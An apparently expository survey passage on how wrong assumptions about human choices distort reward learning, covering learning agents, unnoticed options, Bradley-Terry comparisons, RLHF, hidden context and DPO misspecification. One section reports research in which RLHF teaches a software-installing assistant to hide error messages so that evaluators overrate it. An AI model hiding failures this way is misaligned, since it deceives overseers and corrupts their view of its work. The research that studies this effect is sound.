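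The reward in these tests was known. Laidlaw and Dragan argue that if a model can't explain behavior even with the right reward, it can't recover that reward from behavior. This is too strong in general, because the Boltzmann model can still identify the best policy if people take the best actions most often. However, some Overcooked players repeatedly took a worse action in the same situation, and that result does not cover such behavior. Laidlaw and Dragan's model should infer rewards better, but they left testing this to future work.

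### People who are still learning

People make fewer mistakes at a task as they practice it. Suppose Ines doesn't know at first that she likes coffee more than tea, and takes each half the time for 20 afternoons. Then she realizes that coffee is worth 1 more to her and takes it 73% of the time. An observer who assumes she knew this from the start, and uses her overall rates, infers a difference of about 0.78 after 100 afternoons and 0.98 after 1,000, because the early afternoons become a smaller share of the data.

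Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, prove a general version of this for people who follow the Boltzmann model with their current estimates of the rewards. The observer infers rewards from the logarithms of the overall choice rates, with a known β and a fixed average reward. After t − 1 choices, with high probability, the largest error for any option is at most about

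(2 / (βκ)) · √(2 log(2|A|T/ε) / (t − 1)) + f(t − 1) / (κ(t − 1)).

Here |A| is the number of options, T is the total number of choices, and ε is the probability that the bound fails. κ is the smallest choice rate, whether observed or implied by the true rewards, and f is the sum of the person's errors so far. The first term comes from the observer's limited data and the second from the person's early ignorance. Both shrink over time if the person's estimates improve quickly enough and the person keeps choosing every option reasonably often.

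No method can guarantee an accurate reward if the observer assumes only that the person's average loss compared with the best option shrinks to zero. Someone who always takes coffee over tea meets this condition whether tea is worthless or just as good as coffee, so the observer can't tell from their choices which is true.

The observer can still find a good option by copying the person's most recent choice. If rewards are between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss from copying exceeds the person's total loss by at most 1. Copying is enough for an assistant that faces the same choice as the person, but not for one that has to know the second-best option when the best one, such as coffee, runs out.

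Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, try to recover a learner's current beliefs about the options rather than the options' true values. They consider learners who explore, sometimes choosing an option because they are unsure about it. In Thompson sampling, a common rule of this kind, the learner draws a plausible value for each option from its current beliefs and takes the option with the highest draw.

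An observer who mistakes such exploration for Boltzmann noise can misread a drop in uncertainty as a much stronger preference. Suppose Ines believes that coffee is worth 0.5 more than tea, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for coffee's value and 1 for tea's. Under Thompson sampling, she takes tea 31% of the time, and an observer who assumes a β of 1 infers a difference of 0.8. After she drinks more tea, the standard deviation for tea falls to 0.2, while her estimates happen to stay the same. She now takes tea only 1.3% of the time, and the observer infers a difference of 4.4.

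Petriconi and colleagues correct for this by calculating the learner's uncertainty, which in their model depends only on how often the learner has tried each option and not on the results. They assume choice probabilities of the form

q(a) = v((μ(a) − k) / σ(a)),

where μ(a) is the believed worth of option a, σ(a) is its uncertainty, v is a known increasing function, and k makes the probabilities add up to 1. Undoing v and multiplying by σ(a) gives the believed worth of each option, apart from the constant k, which cancels in comparisons.

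If the learner follows a rule other than the assumed one, the error bound depends on two quantities. One is ε, the largest difference between the actual and assumed choice probabilities. The other is the largest difference between the learner's beliefs and those the assumed rule would produce from the same experience. The bound adds the second quantity directly and multiplies ε by a factor that depends on how steeply the inverse of v rises. This factor can be very large when probabilities are near 0 or 1, so the analysis excludes choices where either the chosen option or the learner's most frequent one had a probability below a set limit.

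In simulations with four options and 2,000 choices, the method was applied to learners following other rules, including Thompson sampling. In one test, only the observer's v was wrong, and the error was above zero but stayed bounded.

These tests were favorable to the method. The observer knew the learner's exact choice probabilities, and the tests included only runs in which the mismatch was small enough for the theorem to apply. With the limit set at 0.4, the observer inferred beliefs only when the learner was almost equally likely to choose either of two options. The main error measure assigns zero error to all other choices, so it falls as the learner comes to favor one option, even if the inferred beliefs don't become more accurate.

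## Errors about which options the person had

If Ines eats an apple at a meeting, an observer learns little about her tastes without knowing what else was on the table. She may barely like apples if the only alternative was a stale biscuit, or like them a lot if there was also a fresh cake and she saw it.

The choice set is the set of options that an observer assumes a person chose from. The Boltzmann formula sums over these options in its denominator, so an error in the set can distort the inferred reward even if the rest of the model is right. Suppose coffee, tea and juice are worth 3, 2 and 1 to Ines and her β is 1, but she notices the coffee machine on only half of all afternoons. She then takes coffee 33% of the time, tea 49% and juice 18%. An observer who assumes that she always considers all three drinks infers that tea is worth 0.4 more to her than coffee, although coffee is actually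 worth 1 more than tea. The inferred difference between tea and juice is still correct, because she always notices both. Coffee would be her most frequent choice only if she noticed the machine on at least 64% of afternoons.

### Feedback as a choice from a set

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use choice sets to describe many kinds of human feedback with one formula. An observer has to specify a set of options and a grounding function, which translates each option into robot behavior that has a reward. In this model, the person chooses by the Boltzmann formula, where the sum runs over this set and the total reward of each option's behavior replaces the option's long-run value. If an option stands for several behaviors, the formula uses their average reward.

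| Feedback | Options in the set | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | the two behaviors on display | itself |
| Demonstration | every behavior the person could have shown | itself |
| Correction | every push the person could have given the robot | the robot's planned path, smoothly bent by the push |
| Switching off | pressing the button or doing nothing | stopping on the spot or carrying on |
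| Spoken instruction | every instruction the person could have given | an even mix of the behaviors that fit it |

The options a person rejects can provide much of the information about what they want. For example, a robot told not to go into the water could obey by standing still, but someone who wanted it to stand still would have said so.

The person sees the full set of options only when the feedback is a comparison. For other kinds of feedback, the observer has to guess the set, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead to worse inferences. Later work often still treats the set as known. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) lists a fixed set for each type of feedback, and *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) assumes that a demonstrator chooses among all possible actions at every step.

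### The peanuts she didn't notice

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied what happens when a robot wrongly guesses which options a person was choosing from. In their opening example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because she doesn't notice a cheaper, dull packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes she saw both infers that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

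A version with three options and two candidate rewards shows the size of the effect. The observer initially treats the two rewards as equally likely and assumes β = 1.

| Candidate reward | Flashy peanuts | Flashy chocolate | Plain large peanuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines wants peanuts for her money | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Ines likes flashy packaging | 2 | 2 | 0 |

In fact, Ines wants peanuts for her money. She doesn't notice the plain packet and buys the flashy peanuts.

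With the right choice set, which contains only the two flashy products, the probability of this purchase is e²/(e² + 1) = 0.88 under the first reward and e²/(e² + e²) = 0.50 under the second. The observer now gives the first reward a probability of 0.88/(0.88 + 0.50), or 64%.

If the observer wrongly includes the plain packet, the two probabilities become e²/(e² + 1 + e⁴) = 0.12 and e²/(e² + e² + 1) = 0.47. The first reward's probability falls to 20%.

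The difference matters to an assistant that knows about the plain packet and buys whatever has the highest expected reward. At 64%, the plain packet has an expected reward of 2.6 and the flashy peanuts 2, so the assistant correctly buys the plain packet. At 20%, the plain packet's expected reward is 0.8, so the assistant repeats Ines's mistake. After five identical purchases, the odds are 17 to 1 in favor of the truth with the right set of options and about 1,000 to 1 against it with the wrong set.

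### Five kinds of error

Freedman and colleagues classify errors by how the assumed set of options overlaps with the real one and by where the best option across both sets lies. The letter in a class name is A if the best option is in both sets and B if it is only in the assumed set. The number is 1 if the assumed set only omits real options, 2 if it only includes false ones, and 3 if it does both. There is no class B1, because a set that only omits options can't contain a better one than the real set does. They exclude cases where the person chooses something outside the assumed set, since the robot could then detect the error and fall back on a safe policy.

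The researchers tested each class in four simulated grids of 20 by 20 cells with patches of lava. They drew 24 random pairs of real and assumed option sets per class. The robot knew the reward for reaching the goal and had to infer the weights for lava and for each step taken. A simulated person demonstrated the best path in the real set, and the robot interpreted it using the assumed set. Regret is the true reward lost by using the assumed set instead of the real one, so it is negative when the assumed set leads to a better policy.

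| Class | Assumed set | Best option | Robot's typical confidence | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | too small | in both sets | too high | 0.04 |
| A2 | too large | in both sets | too low | −0.04 |
| A3 | some missing, some added | in both sets | too high | −0.001 |
| B2 | too large | only in the assumed set | too low | 0.23 |
| B3 | some missing, some added | only in the assumed set | no clear pattern | 2.06 |

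The median regret was zero in every class, so the high average for B3 comes from a minority of cases with very high regret. The worst B3 case had a regret of 24.7, compared with 1.6 for the worst case in B2 and 1.2 for the worst in A3.

The results for A1 and A2 mirror each other because swapping the real and assumed sets turns one class into the other. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is zero if every pair of sets is as likely as the swapped pair and the person would choose the same option from both. Regret is the return with the right set minus the return with the wrong one, so swapping the sets reverses its sign, and the gains and losses cancel.

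This is reassuring only about errors that are equally likely in both directions. A designer who assumes that people notice everything will always make the set of options too large, so the errors don't cancel out. Individual errors can also be harmful even if the average is zero, and the standard deviation of regret in A1 and A2 was 0.49.

Another test used a more realistic bias. The simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, perhaps because "goal" suggests an end point. The robot's set also included one path that avoided the lava. The person therefore demonstrated a long path through lava. The robot treated the better path as one the person had rejected, and its regret was 0.67.

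### Learning the opposite of the truth

The worst errors occur when the person picks the best of a few bad options and the robot compares that choice only with better ones. In one B3 example, the person could demonstrate only two poor paths and picked the one with slightly less lava. The robot's set omitted the rejected path and contained only shorter paths with less lava, so the robot concluded that the person liked lava and long paths.

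The same thing can happen in a bakery. Suppose four pastries are worth 0, 1, 2 and 3 to Ines, but she notices only the two worst and buys the one worth 1. The observer uses a β of 1 and has to decide between her true reward and its negative, which it initially considers equally likely.

| Pastries in the assumed set | Observer's conclusion |
|---|---|
| 0 and 1 (correct) | true reward, with odds of 2.7 to 1 |
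| 0, 1, 2 and 3 (class B2) | opposite reward, with odds of 2.7 to 1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 (class B3) | opposite reward, with odds of 7.4 to 1 |

Including the pastry she really rejected makes the observer less confident in the wrong answer but doesn't correct it.

### Which way to err

When the person's real set of options is unknown, Freedman and colleagues suggest erring on the side of a large set, because it is more likely to contain everything the person considered. This makes class B3 less likely.

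This is sensible protection against the most extreme errors, but there is little evidence that using too large a set helps. The average gain in class A2 was 0.04, which chance could easily produce in 24 trials with so much variation. The peanut and goal examples both involve sets that are too large. A large set also removes a useful warning, because the robot can no longer observe the person choosing something outside it.

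They also suggest that the robot look for implausible combinations of option set and choice, and check the set with the person. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, use a similar approach when people overlook features of a task instead of options. Their robot asks for comparisons that focus on the neglected features and explains what to pay attention to. In simulations with few questions, targeting the questions improved on a standard method by up to 30.8%. In a user study, targeting and explanations each improved the inferred reward.

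If the observer has seen many choices, a small set of options can be safer than a large one. Under the Boltzmann formula, the ratio between the choice rates of two options doesn't depend on the other options in the set, so the observer can leave out options the person considered and still compare the remaining ones correctly. In *Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set*, Guevara (2026) proposes including only options that the person has chosen at least once. The observer would then leave the plain peanuts out of Ines's set and draw no conclusion about them.

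Guevara proves that the estimated preferences approach the true ones as the numbers of people and past choices grow. In simulations, as few as five past choices per person seemed to be enough. But the options, their attributes and the choice probabilities must stay the same throughout, so the method would not fix the error in the example where Ines notices the coffee machine only half the time. Guevara also warns against using an arbitrary subset of the real options. The formula generally needs a correction unless the subset was equally likely to arise whichever of its members the person chose.

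### What economists can infer about attention

Economists and marketing researchers call the options a person evaluates the consideration set, and they have tried to infer it together with preferences. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, point out that this inference requires some assumption about attention. Without one, any preference fits any choice, since the person may have ignored every option except the one they chose.

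If removing an unchosen option changes what the person chooses, we can infer that the person had noticed that option and preferred their original choice to it. This inference assumes that removing an option the person hasn't noticed doesn't change which other options they notice.

In an example adapted from theirs, a shopper likes dates best, then figs, almonds and raisins, but visits only the first aisle of a supermarket. The store never puts figs there while it has raisins, so when both are in stock, she sometimes buys raisins but never figs. An observer who assumes that she sees everything concludes that she prefers raisins to figs. But when the store has all four, she buys almonds. If raisins sell out, she switches to figs, and if almonds then sell out too, she switches to dates. The first switch shows that she prefers almonds to raisins, and the second shows that she prefers figs to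 almonds, so she must prefer figs to raisins.

This method requires choices from several different menus. Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, assume that a person notices each option with its own fixed probability, and show that choice frequencies then determine both these probabilities and the person's ranking. However, the observer needs data from every possible menu, as Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021) note in *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?*

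Abaluck and Adams-Prassl use price changes instead. In standard models where people consider everything, a price rise for product A affects demand for B exactly as much as the same rise for B affects demand for A. If a higher price also changes how much attention people pay, this symmetry breaks down. Suppose people stay with a default insurance plan unless its price, p₀, prompts them to look at all the alternatives, which happens with probability μ. Then

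∂ log μ / ∂p₀ = (∂sⱼ/∂p₀ − ∂s₀/∂pⱼ) / sⱼ,

where s₀ and sⱼ are the market shares of the default and another plan j. If plan j has a 20% share and the two responses are 3 and 2 percentage points per dollar, a one-dollar rise in the default's price increases the probability of looking by about 5%.

Abaluck and Adams-Prassl tested a related model on 149 students, who made 7,450 choices from known random subsets of 10 products. A standard model that assumed the students always saw all 10 products estimated a price effect of −0.054 per dollar, while one that used the real subsets estimated −0.173. The first model underestimated the students' sensitivity to price because it didn't account for more expensive products appearing more often. Without information about the subsets, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl's method gave −0.157 or −0.196, depending on the estimation technique. The test favored their method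 because they had generated the subsets according to the model they then fitted.

Aguiar and Kashaev (2019) show in *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets* that repeated choices by the same people can also reveal choice sets and preferences together if there are few possible sets or enough repetitions. In data on cereal purchases, they found that ignoring differences in choice sets can bias the estimated preferences.

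With weaker assumptions, the observer gets a range of possible preferences. In *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2019) assume only that each person considers at least some minimum number of options. If Ines considered at least two of the three snacks, for example, the one she bought can't be her least favorite. They applied this approach to car insurance and found that more than three in four households chose a deductible that could be explained only if the household had not considered every option.

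An observer can answer some questions without separating preferences from attention. Bhattacharya and Martin (2026) prove in *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare* that choice probabilities at the relevant prices and incomes are enough to calculate how much compensation people would need after a price change, provided the change doesn't affect which options they consider. Someone who never notices the plain peanuts buys the same things as someone who notices them but likes them least, and both need the same compensation. An assistant that can point out the plain peanuts still needs to know whether the person has overlooked them or likes them least.

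Bhattacharya and Martin also show that price responses are an unreliable test of attention. The responses can be asymmetric even when people consider every option, if income affects their choices. They can also be symmetric when people overlook options, as long as prices don't affect what they notice.

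## Errors in models of how people compare outcomes

People can often judge work that they couldn't do themselves, so many systems learn what people want by showing them two outcomes and asking which is better. The usual model of their answers is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each option i a strength pᵢ above zero and predicts that i beats j with probability pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). Writing each strength as the exponential of a reward r gives

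P(i beats j) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

This is the Boltzmann formula for a choice between two options, with β = 1.

The model is central to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train language models. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, people compare two responses to the same prompt, and a neural network called the reward model learns scores that make their choices as probable as possible. A second stage trains the language model to write responses with high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

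This procedure assumes that everyone who answers has the same reward function, judges by the total reward of what they are shown, and sees everything that matters. It also assumes that their mistakes follow the curve σ.

### What comparisons reveal that demonstrations don't

Comparisons are less sensitive than demonstrations to errors about the environment, but can be more sensitive to errors about noise. When all the assumptions hold, comparisons between complete sequences of events determine the total reward of each sequence, up to a constant. This is because σ, which converts differences in total reward into choice rates, is one-to-one, so each difference can be recovered from the choice rate. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) takes this result from Skalse and colleagues.

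Comparing outcomes directly removes one of the ambiguities that made demonstrations fragile. Ines's decisions about the boat trip revealed only its average value to her, given the odds she believed. If she compares a rough trip with an afternoon at home, her answers show how much she values the rough trip itself, and the observer doesn't need to know the odds of rough water or what she believes about them. The observer also picks the two options, so they are less likely to be wrong about the choice set.

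However, the observer now has to combine the values of separate outcomes, so the distances between those values matter. Suppose Ines values a calm trip at 3, a rough trip at −6 and staying at home at 0, and the water is calm 70% of the time. The trip is worth 0.3 on average, so she should go. If her comparisons contain normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1.7, an observer who assumes the logistic curve σ infers values of 3.2 for a calm trip and −8.5 for a rough one. The inferred average is −0.3, so an assistant using these values would keep her at home. An observer who had instead watched her decide, before she knew the weather, whether to go would have seen her go more often than not.

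The problem is worse if people make no mistakes. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a gamble with equal chances of winning some amount and losing 10. Someone who always picks the better outcome prefers winning to not playing, and not playing to losing. They give the same answers whether the prize is 11, which makes the gamble worth taking, or 9, which doesn't.

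### Judging outcomes or judging decisions

When people compare short clips of behavior, they may care about more than the reward collected during the clip. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge clips by regret, meaning how far the actions fall short of the best ones available. If V*(s) is the highest total reward achievable from state s, and nothing is left to chance, then

regret = V*(first state) − (rewards in the clip + V*(last state)),

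and the probability of preferring clip 1 is σ(regret of clip 2 − regret of clip 1). In environments with chance, regret is the sum of V*(s) − Q*(s, a) over the clip, where Q* is the long-run value of the action taken. A lucky outcome therefore doesn't make up for a bad decision.

For example, suppose Ines is walking home in the rain and each minute has a reward of −1. One clip shows her walking toward home for two minutes, and the other shows her walking away from it for two minutes. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the standard model predicts that people will choose each one half the time. But walking away wastes two minutes and adds another two to the rest of the walk. That clip therefore has a regret of 4, while the other has a regret of 0, so the regret model predicts that people will choose the clip of her walking toward home 98% of the time.

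Knox and colleagues tested both models on people recruited online through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The subjects learned to steer a delivery van around a grid, with rewards shown as dollars, then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing those who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The log loss was 0.57 for the regret model and 0.62 for the summed-reward model, compared with 0.69 for guessing.

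The difference mattered less for the resulting policies. With about 180 preferences or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving, though the regret model usually did slightly better. With about 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often. Knox and colleagues had collected a second batch of preferences purely to help the summed-reward model, which did worse than driving at random without that batch.

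*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) covers the case where people judge outcomes by regret but the learner assumes they judge by summed reward. The learner then mistakes the optimal advantage, which is minus the regret of each action, for the reward. In the rain example, each minute toward home gets 0 and each minute away gets −2. These numbers are the true reward after potential shaping with V* as the potential, so they rank policies in the same order as the true reward.

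The more serious danger is that comparisons between clips of equal length cannot identify a constant added to the reward at every step. Under the summed-reward model, a reward of +1 per minute in the rain predicts the same preferences as −1, but with +1 the best plan is never to go home. In Knox and colleagues' grids, where a delivery could end after different numbers of steps, the summed-reward model did very badly until they added a correction. Comparing complete walks of different lengths would reveal the constant.

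The regret model avoids this problem. With unlimited data, it identifies the optimal policies even if the discount factor is unknown, as long as the planner uses the inferred reward and discount factor together. But it assumes that people recognize the best actions when they see them, which is less likely in unfamiliar tasks. It also loses the main advantage of comparisons, because the observer has to know the dynamics again. Someone who judges the decision to take the boat trip gives the same verdict whether the water turned out rough or calm.

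### People who want different things

A reward model is usually trained on answers pooled from many people, without information about who gave which answer. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for any information that affects the answers but is missing from the model's input, such as a person's identity, their mood, or the instructions they were following.

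In their main example, a chatbot helps students apply to college, and its developers ask users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and find the information a slight nuisance, worth −1, while for the other 20% it is worth 20, so including it is worth an average of 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2. If every user picks what is better for them, 80% of the answers are against including it. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to these answers gives a reward difference of log(0.2/0.8), or about −1.4, so the chatbot learns to leave the information out.

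No other way of processing these answers would reliably fix this. If the grant information were worth only 2 to low-income students, leaving it out would be better on average, but the answers would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no algorithm can recover even the order of average rewards from comparisons with hidden context.

They also show that if every pair of options is equally likely to come up, the reward fitted by the standard method instead ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. This ranking can be wrong even if the majority prefers the option with the higher average value in every pair. Suppose 55% of Ines's colleagues value coffee at 10, tea at 1 and juice at 0, and the other 45% value coffee at 0, tea at 2 and juice at 1. Coffee has by far the highest average value,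 and a majority prefers it to each alternative. But coffee wins only 55% of its comparisons, while tea wins 45% against coffee and 100% against juice, so the fitted reward ranks tea first. If nobody had been asked about juice, the fitted reward would have ranked coffee first.

If hidden context adds independent noise with the same well-behaved distribution to every option, the fitted reward still ranks the options correctly by average value. Normally distributed errors of judgment meet this condition, but a lasting disagreement about coffee does not.

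Siththaranjan and colleagues address this by learning a distribution of scores for each response, so that a wide spread reveals disagreement. They tested the method on a public dataset in which half the comparisons favored the more helpful response and half the more harmless one, but they did not label for the reward model which was which. The table shows how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. It also shows how often each model matched people's judgments of which of two ordinary responses was more helpful.

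| Training data and scoring | Favored the harmful answer | Agreed on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only, one score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only, one score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, one score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, average of a score distribution | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, lowest 1% of a score distribution | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning a distribution helped only when Siththaranjan and colleagues scored each response by the low end of its distribution, which penalizes responses that rank high in one group of comparisons and low in the other. This caution suits harmful answers but would not help the students who need the grant information, since most users dislike that information. The researchers tested only the reward models' scores and did not train a chatbot on them.

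### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

A demonstrator usually knows what they did, but an evaluator may see only a summary of what an AI system did. Lang and colleagues study an evaluator who forms a belief about what happened and compares outcomes by their expected reward under that belief. A learner that assumes the evaluator saw everything infers how good each outcome looks to the evaluator rather than how good it is.

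In one example, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages from the log. Suppose installation succeeds half the time. A success is worth 6, a visible failure −4, and a hidden failure −5 because it is harder to repair. If the log is empty, the evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 90% chance that it did nothing, which is worth 0. The evaluator therefore values an empty log at −0.5.

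| What the assistant does | True average reward | How it looks to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | −0.5 |
| Installs and shows errors | 1 | 1 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0.5 | 2.75 |

RLHF teaches this assistant to hide errors, because a log that shows errors would look better to the evaluator than an empty one only if the evaluator thought there was more than an 80% chance that a failure had been hidden from the empty log.

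Lang and colleagues use the term deceptive inflation for cases where a policy looks better because the evaluator overestimates it more. The opposite problem is overjustification, where the policy gives up real reward to stop the evaluator from underestimating it. For instance, an evaluator who suspects that a quiet assistant has done nothing may teach it to produce long logs that users don't want.

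They prove that when observations are deterministic, at least one of these problems occurs whenever RLHF selects a suboptimal policy over an optimal one that doesn't look best. The learned policy looks better than the optimal policy but is worse, so the gap between its apparent and true reward must be larger. That gap is the average overestimate minus the average underestimate, so the overestimate must be higher, the underestimate lower, or both.

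Knowing exactly what the evaluator believes may not be enough to infer what they value. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors. If the evaluator considers both equally likely, the feedback determines only the average value of the two kinds of success. An average of 6 could mean that both are worth 6, or that success is worth 16 with errors hidden and −4 without, in which case the assistant should hide errors. In four simulated settings, Lang and colleagues compared ordinary RLHF with a learner given the evaluator's beliefs. Ordinary RLHF found the best policy in none of them, while the other learner found it in three, though they attributed one of those results to luck.

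When no such ambiguity remains, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred total rewards. The error in the rewards is at most the product of the error in the beliefs, the size of the true rewards, and a factor that depends on the beliefs. This is more encouraging than Skalse and Abate's results for demonstrations, where no error about the dynamics was small enough to guarantee a small error in the inferred rewards. But like Hong and colleagues' bound, this guarantee assumes that the ambiguity behind the negative results is absent.

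Nobody can write down an evaluator's beliefs about every possible sequence of events, so Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe beliefs in terms of features. They assume that the evaluator multiplies how strongly they believe each feature is present by how much they value it, and that their judgment is the sum of these products. In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and a ball, and evaluators thought it was grasping the ball. A learner given this belief can attribute their approval to grasping instead of hovering.

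This works without ambiguity if the evaluator's beliefs vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. If the evaluator believes every grasp is gentle, their approval doesn't show how much they value grasping and gentleness separately, which matters if the hand can also grasp roughly.

Lang and Forré also show, more practically, that the belief model doesn't have to be exact. It is enough that the model can represent every combination of values and judgments that the true one allows, and that it leaves no ambiguity of its own. For example, a model that tracks thumb contact and finger contact separately can still work for an evaluator who thinks only of touching, if touching is a weighted sum of the two both in reality and in the evaluator's beliefs. They suggest building such models from the internal representations of large AI models, but their work is theoretical and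 they have not tried this.

### The wrong noise curve

The link function is the curve that turns a difference in reward into a choice probability. If people compare every pair of options equally often, a wrong link function distorts the spacing of the inferred rewards but not their order. If some pairs are missing, it can change the order too. Suppose people have compared only three pairs of drinks: coffee is worth 6 more than juice, tea is worth 3.2 more than juice, and cocoa is worth 3 more than tea. Cocoa is then the favorite, at 6.2 above juice. With the same normally distributed noise as before, a learner that assumes the logistic curve puts coffee 8.5 above juice. It puts tea 3.5 above juice and cocoa 3.2 above tea, so cocoa is only 6.7 above juice. The learner wrongly ranks coffee above cocoa because the logistic curve exaggerates one large difference more than two moderate ones.

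Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, shows that a learner can estimate the curve from the data instead of assuming its shape. This works because differences in reward add up. The difference between cocoa and juice, for example, must equal the difference between cocoa and tea plus the one between tea and juice. With at least three options and sufficiently varied comparisons, only one spacing of the rewards, apart from its scale, satisfies this everywhere. Economists have used such methods since the 1970s. *Sign-SZPO* (2025), which studies reinforcement learning with an unknown link function, traces similar work in machine learning to dueling bandits, where a learner repeatedly picks two options and finds out which one wins.

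Even with the right link function, strong preferences make the inferred reward unstable. In *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, Xu and Kankanhalli (2024) consider a model that predicts one comparison from two others. Suppose people almost always prefer coffee to juice, and choose juice over tea only 2% of the time. If the model learns that coffee beats juice 99.99% of the time, it predicts that coffee beats tea 99.5% of the time. (Xu and Kankanhalli print 96%, but their formula gives 99.5%.) If it learns 98.01% instead, it predicts an even split between coffee and tea. Two training runs could easily differ by this much while predicting the comparisons with juice almost equally well. Xu and Kankanhalli prove that every smooth, symmetric link function has this weakness when probabilities are near 0 or 1.

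If preferences are cyclic, no set of scores can reproduce them, whatever the link function. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives an example with four responses in which people prefer B to D 98% of the time, D to C 94% and C to B 64%. When responses are weighted by how often the language model gives them, the average log-odds favor A and B over C and D, but the best-fitting Bradley-Terry reward gives A and B a lower average score. The fitted reward may not be at fault, since with the same weights A and B win only 48% of their comparisons with C and D. The average log-odds favor A and B largely because of the lopsided comparison between B and D.

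### From the reward model to the trained model

A reward model that predicts people's choices well can produce a bad language model. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that training changes which responses the language model writes, so a reward model that predicted well on the old responses may not do so on the new ones. Typical results are repetitive or very long answers that the reward model scores highly but people dislike.

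*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits the learned reward into a true part and a spurious part that the preference data happen to favor. Suppose users accept a short answer 80% of the time and a padded one 60% of the time, and the language model at first gives each equally often, so users accept 70% of its answers. Longer answers were usually better in the comparison data, so the reward model bases half its score on acceptability and half on length, giving the short answer 0.4 and the padded one 0.8. If the penalty for moving away from the original model has a weight of 0.4, training raises the share of padded answers to 73%, and users accept 65% of answers. With a weight of 0.1, the share rises to 98% and acceptance falls to 60%. The damage therefore depends on the penalty weight as well as the reward model's error, which is the same in both cases.

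Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular alternative to RLHF, skips the separate reward model. It treats

η · log(π(y) / π₀(y))

as the reward of response y, where π is the model in training, π₀ is the original model and η is the weight of the penalty. It then adjusts π until these rewards fit the comparisons under the Bradley-Terry formula. If π can represent every possible distribution over responses, the result is the same as with two-stage RLHF. Real networks can't, because they have far fewer parameters than there are possible responses.

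*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves that this limitation can make DPO fail even if people follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and the data are unlimited. In the paper's example, three responses A, B and C are worth 2, 3 and 1. The model being trained has a single parameter θ and gives the responses with probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1, so it can make A more likely only by making B less likely. The table shows the results for η = 1.

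| Training | A (worth 2) | B (worth 3) | C (worth 1) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO, almost all comparisons between A and C | 67% | 9% | 24% | 1.85 |
| DPO, almost all comparisons between A and B | 19% | 51% | 31% | 2.20 |
| Two-stage RLHF with the correct reward | 9% | 66% | 25% | 2.42 |

In the second row, DPO learns correctly that A is better than C, but the best response almost disappears as a side effect. The outcome depends on which pairs people compared. If its reward model is accurate, two-stage RLHF can't end up worse than where it started in this way, because its second stage evaluates how θ affects all three responses. It still needs enough comparisons to learn all three rewards.

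Gopalan and colleagues propose a fix, AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number to the reward of each response in the training data. These numbers are restricted so that they account for what the model can't express but don't change the policy that two-stage RLHF would choose. Gopalan and colleagues tested AuxDPO with Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The model answered 25% correctly before preference training. After training on general preference data, it answered 27% correctly with DPO and 39% with AuxDPO. When the training data came from the test's own subjects, it answered 47% correctly with DPO and 52% with AuxDPO. These scores measure the trained model, which is what people use, but they don't show that removing the misspecification caused the improvement, because the added numbers might also help training in other ways.

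A wrong link function can also harm the trained model directly. Kallus compared DPO with three new methods that don't assume a particular link function, using simulated preferences whose true link function was the average of two logistic curves shifted in opposite directions. All the methods did well with no shift, but DPO's policies earned less reward as the shift grew. One of the new methods, which estimates the link function by regression while it trains the policy, did best at every shift. Another uses a logistic approximation in practice and also got worse, though small shifts hurt it less than they hurt DPO.

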